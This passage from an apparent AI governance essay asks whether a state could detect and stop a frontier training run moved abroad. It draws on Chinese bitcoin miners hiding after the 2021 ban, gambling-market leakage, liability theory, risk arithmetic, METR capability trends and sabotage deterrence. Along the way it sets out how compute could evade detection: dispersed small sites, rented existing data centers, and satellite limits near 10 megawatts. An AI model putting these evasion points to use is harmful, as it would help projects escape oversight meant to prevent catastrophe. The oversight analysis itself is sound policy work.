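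But China's share probably never reached zero. The measured share jumped from almost nothing to 22.3 percent in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) describes a real comeback of that size within a month as unlikely, because miners would have needed time to find or build hidden sites. It suggests that many had kept running while pretending to be abroad, then switched to connections inside China once they felt safer. A nearby connection pays slightly better, because a correct guess that arrives late may earn nothing.

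In August 2021, Ireland and Germany appeared to have 9.2 percent of world mining between them, although researchers knew of hardly any mining there. In the next set of data, their combined share dropped to about 5 percent as China's reappeared. Some of the miners recorded in Ireland and Germany may have been in China all along. China's reported share of zero therefore seems to reflect both a large but temporary shutdown and a smaller amount of mining recorded in the wrong country.

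### Why miners could move quickly and return unseen

By late December 2021, total mining had almost fully recovered, about six months after its lowest point. Many Chinese miners already had experience moving their machines, because every year they took them from Xinjiang, which relies mainly on coal, to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydroelectric power there is cheap. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 percent, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1 to 9.6 percent.

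A mining machine is about the size of a shoebox and works independently of other machines. It receives a short description of the current problem, makes its guesses, and sends back a small amount of data over an ordinary internet connection. Mining pools pay each miner in proportion to the work done, so ten machines in a shed earn about a thousandth of what 10,000 machines earn in a warehouse. A miner can therefore split a large operation among many small sites and lose little except economies of scale, and if the police find one site, the others can keep earning.

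The Cambridge researchers say underground miners in China used exactly this approach, with small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports that industry sources often mentioned Xinjiang as the destination for new machines, but that nobody could confirm how many were there. It gives China's mining in late 2025 as 145 billion billion guesses a second. If the machines used 20 joules per trillion guesses, which is typical of recent models, the power required would be:

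(145 × 10¹⁸ guesses per second) × (20 joules ÷ 10¹² guesses) = 2.9 gigawatts

Outsiders know that Chinese miners use more than twice as much power as the computers at Colossus 2, but not where most of the miners are. But outsiders have not searched as hard as governments would search for a forbidden AI project, and some miners may not be hiding from local officials. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that the province had electricity it could not send elsewhere. A source at a machine maker said some local governments had built too many data centers and had spare computing capacity. Officials in such places may prefer to earn money from the power and leave the miners alone.

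Sales records are better evidence of mining's return to China than photographs. Canaan, a leading maker of mining machines, got 2.8 percent of its revenue from China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. Selling the machines is still legal there, so sales appear in the company's accounts even when buyers conceal where they use them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend a similar approach to AI. They would rely more on tracking chips from the factory than on finding buildings, because a government could probably hide groups of a few thousand chips, but they think an international agreement would benefit from both.

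The miners who left China needed hosts with spare electricity, and Kazakhstan became the second-largest mining country within months. Its share of global mining rose from 8.2 percent in April 2021 to 18.1 percent in August. Power cuts followed toward the end of the year. In January 2022 the government shut down the internet for a week during political unrest. It also raised taxes on miners and began to crack down on unregistered ones. Kazakhstan's share fell to 13.2 percent in January, mostly because mining grew elsewhere. The amount of mining in the country was only about 9 percent below its October peak.

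Kazakhstan could put pressure on the miners because they were using its grid. They had left a government that banned them for one that only considered them expensive to host, and they could move again if the terms got worse. A frontier developer would not have that option because it could not move its site by truck.

### What carries over to frontier training

Like crypto mining, frontier training needs cheap power and specialized machines from a few suppliers, and it doesn't need to be near customers. Unlike mining machines, chips training one model can't work in small, independent groups, because they have to exchange results constantly. A developer could spread a run over several sites, but the fast links between them and the large order of chips would leave other evidence of the project.

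A frontier project's size makes it easier to find only while training needs a large site. Satellite detection seems to become unreliable at 10 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, training that needs a gigawatt would need only 10 megawatts after two years, or after a little over four at the lower estimate of threefold. A developer who only wanted to train a particular banned model could then hide much as the miners do.

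### What would settle how well detection works

None of the published figures measures how often analysts would find a large site they had not already heard about. Governments could measure this in several regions, including some outside the United States, where electricity companies have a complete list of large power users. Analysts would search these regions without seeing the lists, and the results would show how many data centers they found at each size and how many factories they mistook for data centers.

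Where no complete list exists, two teams could search the same region separately. Suppose one finds 40 sites, the other finds 50, and 25 are on both lists. The second team has found 25 of the first team's 40, or five-eighths. If it found the same fraction of all the sites in the region, the total is:

50 ÷ (25/40) = 80 sites

The teams found 65 different sites between them, so both missed about 15. The method assumes that a site one team misses is no harder than average for the other to find. If both overlook buildings without visible fans, the true number missed is higher.

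Such tests should also record how soon the analysts notice that a site has started running and whether they can name its user before the contract becomes public. A 100-day training run could end before a slow but accurate search found it. The new heat-sensing satellite may help analysts notice sooner, but it is too early to say how much, because the Federation of American Scientists lists heat images of working data centers as a subject for further research.

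### Being seen and being stopped

A home state would know where a relocated gigawatt project was but would have no jurisdiction, meaning no legal authority to give orders there. China had the opposite problem with its underground crypto miners. It had jurisdiction but could not find them all, or in some provinces may not have tried very hard.

Visibility may not matter much, mainly because a project that its host welcomes has no reason to hide. The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus together, so a satellite image of it reveals no secret. Companies may even exaggerate their progress. The Emirati company Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its new data center in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and thinks the steelwork was only nearing completion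 in August.

xAI's two sites in Memphis show how much the response to a detected site depends on someone having the authority to act. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the first Colossus site, where the company had permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and only 12 were visible by October. At Colossus 2, pollution measurable by satellite kept rising until August 2026, although Mississippi's records listed every turbine. Clear evidence did not always lead to quick action, even at American sites under American law. A foreign government would have less authority over a site in Abu Dhabi than regulators in Tennessee and Mississippi had over these.

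Two good arguments remain that visibility would help the home state. The first is that it gives the home state time to act. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and even free satellite images can show when workers start clearing the land. The chips go in near the end. A home state that noticed early could try to persuade the host, warn investors and hold back the chips while export controls are at their strongest. If it learned of the project only after training began, most of those options would be gone.

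The other argument is that commercial images help in diplomacy. A government can publish them without exposing its spies, and other countries can check them, so a host can't easily deny that a site exists. There is a nuclear precedent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to check what governments say about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also expects images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

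Nuclear inspectors can visit those sites because governments have agreed to it by treaty. A country hosting a relocated AI project would probably have no such agreement with the home state. Images could then support a demand for access, but the host would decide whether to grant it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze the response to a violation, so their fairly encouraging conclusions about large sites apply only to finding them.

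The argument about time also has a large exception, because a developer that rents an existing site clears no land and installs no new cooling towers. If it took over the whole Johor data center from tenants who were already using it heavily, the building would look the same from above and give off about the same heat. The home state would have to learn of the new tenant from the site's owner, its suppliers or someone working on the project.

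## How the risk of a single irreversible disaster changes the comparison

If a home state reaches a relocated project only after training has finished, its order has failed in its only purpose, which was to stop the training. Gambling and financial regulators can tolerate late or partial success because of the kind of harm they are trying to prevent.

### How much leakage a gambling regulator accepts

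Since 2019 Sweden has required a licence from any company that aims online betting or casino games at people in Sweden. Spelinspektionen's *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026), a report by the country's gambling regulator, estimates that licensed firms had 84 percent of the market in 2025, compared with well under 50 percent before the reform. The figure is a share of what firms keep after paying out winnings, and it leaves out state monopolies and charity lotteries. Licensed firms kept 18.7 billion kronor, so unlicensed ones kept about:

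18.7 billion ÷ 0.84 − 18.7 billion ≈ 3.6 billion kronor

The 84 percent figure is a rough estimate, the average of 89 percent from a survey of gamblers and 78 percent from a measurement of web traffic, according to SBC News' *Sweden’s channelisation rate falls as black market users cite better incentives* (2026). The traffic measurement probably understates licensed firms' share because it misses visits through phone apps, where they make 38 percent of their turnover.

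Sweden wanted 90 percent of gambling to go to licensed firms, but their share had stayed at around 85 to 87 percent since 2019 (SBC News, 2025). In the Netherlands, licensed firms took only 53 percent of gambling revenue in the second half of 2025, down from 56 percent at the start of the year (SBC News, 2026). Both countries have kept their licensing systems.

Regulators can tolerate this because gambling harm consists of many separate cases. A gambler who returns to a licensed site is better protected from then on, whatever other gamblers do, and a court can sometimes make a dishonest firm pay back what it took. Some of the harm is permanent, since gambling debts have driven people to suicide, but it doesn't spread from one gambler to the whole country. Finance also relies on compensation. If an American bank fails, federal insurance normally covers each depositor for up to $250,000. A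 general banking collapse would be too large for any insurance fund, so regulators also make banks hold capital in advance.

Leakage can also be greatest among the people a rule most needs to restrain. The Swedish Gambling Authority's *Channelling level on the Swedish gambling market in 2024* (2025) estimated that 96 percent of gamblers had used the licensed market that year but that only 85 percent of the money stayed there, which suggests that unlicensed sites attract heavier gamblers. In the survey for 2025, the most common specific reason for using an unlicensed site was having been on Spelpaus, the national register that lets people ban themselves from gambling, though only 53 people answered the question. A ban on AI training might leak in a similar way. The developers most willing to leave would be those who thought the danger exaggerated, and they might also take the fewest precautions.

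### Rules before the harm or payment after it

The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Liability makes people pay for harm they have caused, while safety regulation tells them in advance what they may do. In the paper, which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, he gave four considerations for choosing between them:

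1. **Knowledge.** If companies understand the risk better than the government does, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
2. **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed everything a company owns, liability gives it too little reason to be careful, and advance rules work better.
3. **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** If victims may be unable to sue, this also favors advance rules.
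4. **Administrative costs.** Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm has occurred, whereas inspectors have to check everyone.

For a harm that nobody could pay for, the second consideration outweighs the rest. Suppose a training run has a 2 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and the developer has assets of $50 billion. The expected damage is:

0.02 × $10 trillion = $200 billion

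But the developer can lose only what it has, so the expected cost to the developer is:

0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion

The threat of a lawsuit would therefore justify spending at most $1 billion on precautions, even though society would gain from spending up to $200 billion. Insurance would not close the gap, because no insurer could pay $10 trillion either. If a disaster killed most people, no court would remain to hear a lawsuit.

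The third consideration points the same way for a relocated project, since victims would have to sue in the host's courts or persuade the host to enforce a foreign judgment. The best argument against a ban is that developers know much more about their models than officials do, so a government might forbid a harmless training run and lose its benefits. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on one. A government could forbid the most dangerous training and still make developers pay for smaller harms, such as a cyberattack carried out by one of their models.

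Home states have often regained power over relocated companies by methods closer to liability than to advance rules. The United States, for example, penalised Binance for past offences, and the penalty was worth imposing because the company still existed and could afford to pay. Advance rules are useful only if the state can enforce them before the harm occurs.

### Adding up the risk from several projects

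Suppose each project that escapes a ban has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and that one project's luck does not affect another's. A single project avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* projects all avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The total risk is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Nobody knows the real value of *p*. With 2 percent as an illustration:

- One project: 1 − 0.98 = 2 percent
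- Five projects: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent

If 30 developers wanted to train a forbidden model and the ban leaked as much as Swedish gambling regulation does, about five projects would go ahead. Without the ban, all 30 would, and the total risk of disaster would be about 45 percent. The leaky ban would therefore prevent most of the danger, but it would leave a risk of almost 10 percent, which no government would accept for a nuclear power plant.

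The table shows that a single project's escape means defeat for the state only if each project is very dangerous.

| Projects that escape | Total risk at 2% each | Total risk at 50% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 96.9% |

If five projects each carry a 2 percent risk of disaster, stopping one lowers the total risk by 1.8 percentage points, almost as much as if it had been the only project to escape. Stopping some of the projects therefore reduces the risk nearly in proportion to the number stopped. If each carries a 50 percent risk, stopping one lowers the total by only about 3 points, and the state has to stop nearly all of them before the world is much safer.

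The formula may overstate or understate the risk. If the danger came from something all five projects shared, such as the same flawed training method, they would tend to fail or succeed together, and the total risk would be closer to 2 percent than to 9.6. But developers that had moved to avoid a safety rule might be less careful than average, which would raise *p*.

The risk also builds up with time. If the five projects each trained one new model a year for three years, the 15 training runs would carry a total risk of disaster of about 26 percent. A state that closed all five projects at the end of the third year would prevent only the later runs. Britain's seven-year wait to license offshore bookmakers also did harm, but the harm done in the early years did not threaten the later ones.

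### What a year's delay could mean

Later models may be more dangerous than earlier ones, so *p* could rise while the home state is still in court. METR has the best-known measure of how quickly AI is improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the length of tasks AI can do was doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and count an AI as able to do tasks of that length if it succeeds half the time. Over a legal dispute lasting 12 months:

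12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings, and 2^3.3 ≈ 10

The best public models can do tasks of up to 27 hours. If that limit grew tenfold in a year, it would reach 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. China took about 13 months from the Manus founders' departure to the start of the company's separation from Meta. At the same rate, the limit would grow twelvefold in that time.

The doubling time seems fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, so the time horizon would increase eightfold to thirteenfold in a year. The reanalysis did not test for one possible error, that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. The choice of period used to estimate the trend matters more. In a January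 note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave the long-run doubling time as six to seven months, which would make the increase in a year only three- to fourfold.

A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

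The tasks are mostly about software, and AI does much worse at some other work. Its time horizon for using a computer by looking at the screen was 40 to 100 times shorter, according to the METR note. METR also warned that the longest projects people do usually involve working with others, which the tests leave out. In November's results, AI still did badly when tasks required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

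Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He compared estimates based on METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the METR-based estimates of task length were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

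None of these numbers measures danger. A model might be harmless even if it can do seven weeks of programming, and a model that fails at most long tasks might still help someone past the one step in making a weapon that they couldn't manage alone. METR's measure is most relevant to dangers that involve long software tasks, such as a sustained cyberattack or AI research done with little human help. It also tracks the best models from the richest developers, and a relocated project with less computing power would probably improve more slowly than they have.

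The home state would have a timing problem even if AI stopped improving, because a 12-month legal dispute leaves time for three consecutive 100-day training runs and the project might need only one.

### Whether higher stakes bring stronger means

The stakes make the home state's task harder by leaving it less time and less room for error. They could also make it easier, because a government that fears a catastrophe will take measures it would not take against offshore gambling. The United States did not freeze Antigua's assets or threaten its banks to keep betting sites away from Americans. It might do both to a country hosting a training run that it thought could kill millions of people, and might also cut off that country's chips and military protection. Such pressure would matter most for a project that the host government pays for and keeps to itself.

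Sanctions are slow, though. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear program in December 2006, and Iran agreed to limit the program in July 2015. The threat of sanctions might work faster, but only if the host believed it before training began. Once a run was halfway through, a host that expected to gain a great deal from the model could decide to accept the sanctions and finish.

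A treaty would avoid some of this delay because countries would agree on the rules and inspections beforehand. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many such agreements, even if they needed to do so soon, by giving inspectors access to data centers. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras without any new technology. They could also limit how much data flows between groups of chips. In one version, 128 chips could communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the site. The operator could still use the site to answer users' questions, since text takes up little data, but could not efficiently train a large model there.

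Inspectors could tell whether a rented data center was set up for training, which satellite images do not show. However, most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart examine need years of research, and all of them need political will and some cooperation from the country under inspection. A country that had just accepted a project that moved to escape regulation would be unlikely to agree to inspections.

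### Deterrence by sabotage

The most forceful proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a country close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centers. Because every government would know this, none would try to race ahead. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

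Their subject is rivalry between great powers, but a home state could make the same threat against a relocated project. Data centers are large, fixed and hard to defend, as the Iranian attacks on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed. A successful cyberattack could also delay a run within days, faster than any court or sanction is likely to.

Some of the proposal's critics are themselves deeply afraid of advanced AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for MIRI, argue for building the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They accept that threats of sabotage could slow AI down with little international cooperation, but they rate the risk of war as high and doubt that the situation would be stable. It would last only while governments could see and damage one another's projects. They probably can now, because frontier training needs many thousands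 of chips, but that could change.

Barnett and Scher also point out that each project would have to be secure enough to keep its models from terrorists, yet open enough for foreign governments to spy on it and sabotage it. A relocated project might be neither, since it could have weaker protection against thieves than a large American developer, and a host that expected an attack might hide the project or spread it over several sites.

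The nuclear comparison is also weak because mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, while sabotage has to come before the disaster. At that point a government has to rely on its own judgment that a training run has become too dangerous, and the host may honestly disagree. Destroying the chips would not destroy any copies of the saved model, so the team could resume training elsewhere. If the team rented the site, an attack could also cut off the site's other customers.

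Whether sabotage is worth the danger depends on the same *p* as before. If a project has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping it lowers the total risk by at most two percentage points. An attack with a 3 percent chance of starting an equally terrible war would add more risk than it removed. If the project's chance of catastrophe were 50 percent, the same attack would look justified. A government that wants to use force therefore has to believe that *p* is high, and its allies will want to know how it arrived at that estimate.

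### If the danger is much smaller

Many people doubt that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case for this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity did, because businesses and public institutions take years to adopt new methods, however capable the models become. This, they argue, gives societies time to notice and correct problems. They also object to policies meant to limit powerful AI to a few organizations, because these are hard to enforce and make everyone depend on those organizations getting things right. They would rather strengthen defenses, for example in cybersecurity, so that one bad model does limited damage.

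For anyone who accepts this, the comparison with finance and gambling largely holds. The main harms would be fraud, discrimination and faulty products, which affect people one at a time and can be partly compensated by courts. Most of these harms would come from AI that people use, so a state could regulate companies through their customers and tolerate some leakage. A project that sold nothing would matter less, and threatening its host with sanctions or sabotage would be far more dangerous than the project itself. If *p* is 0.01 percent rather than zero, the total risk from five escaped projects is only 0.05 percent.

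Naam's doubts, by contrast, are about the speed of progress. If AI is improving more slowly than METR's trend suggests, a home state has more time to win its case before a relocated project reaches a dangerous level, but that level would be just as dangerous.

The doubters are right that estimates of *p* are judgments, not measurements. No AI system has caused a catastrophe of this kind, but that is weak evidence about systems more capable than any so far. METR's finding that models lack judgment somewhat supports the gradual view for now, although their judgment could improve too.

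### Whether governments agree on the danger

The risk of a disaster gives a home state more power only if other governments also believe the risk is real. A host government that doesn't may see an order to stop a training run as an attempt to protect the home state's own AI companies. Antigua made a similar complaint about American gambling restrictions. Banks, chip makers and allies would also be slower to help with sanctions if they thought the danger was a pretext.

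The most important agreement would be between the United States and China, because a host under pressure from one could turn to the other. In November 2023 both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which says that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UAE and Saudi Arabia also signed it. A year later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

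The American and Chinese positions on international control of AI then moved apart. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its plan for American dominance in AI, and three days later China proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. China's proposal sounds more favorable to a treaty, but it heavily emphasized sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries, and proposing a cooperation body does not mean China would accept inspectors in its data centers.

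Both governments have since restricted AI on security grounds. The American order of June 2026 was about cyberattacks, and China says one aim of its proposed export controls is to prevent misuse. Both measures limit what foreigners can get, but neither commits its government to stop a training run at home or to help the other government stop one abroad.

American threats might therefore work on a Gulf state even without Chinese support, provided China did not offer to replace what the United States took away. The United States would have fewer threats left to make against a project in China, and sabotaging it would risk a war between two nuclear powers.
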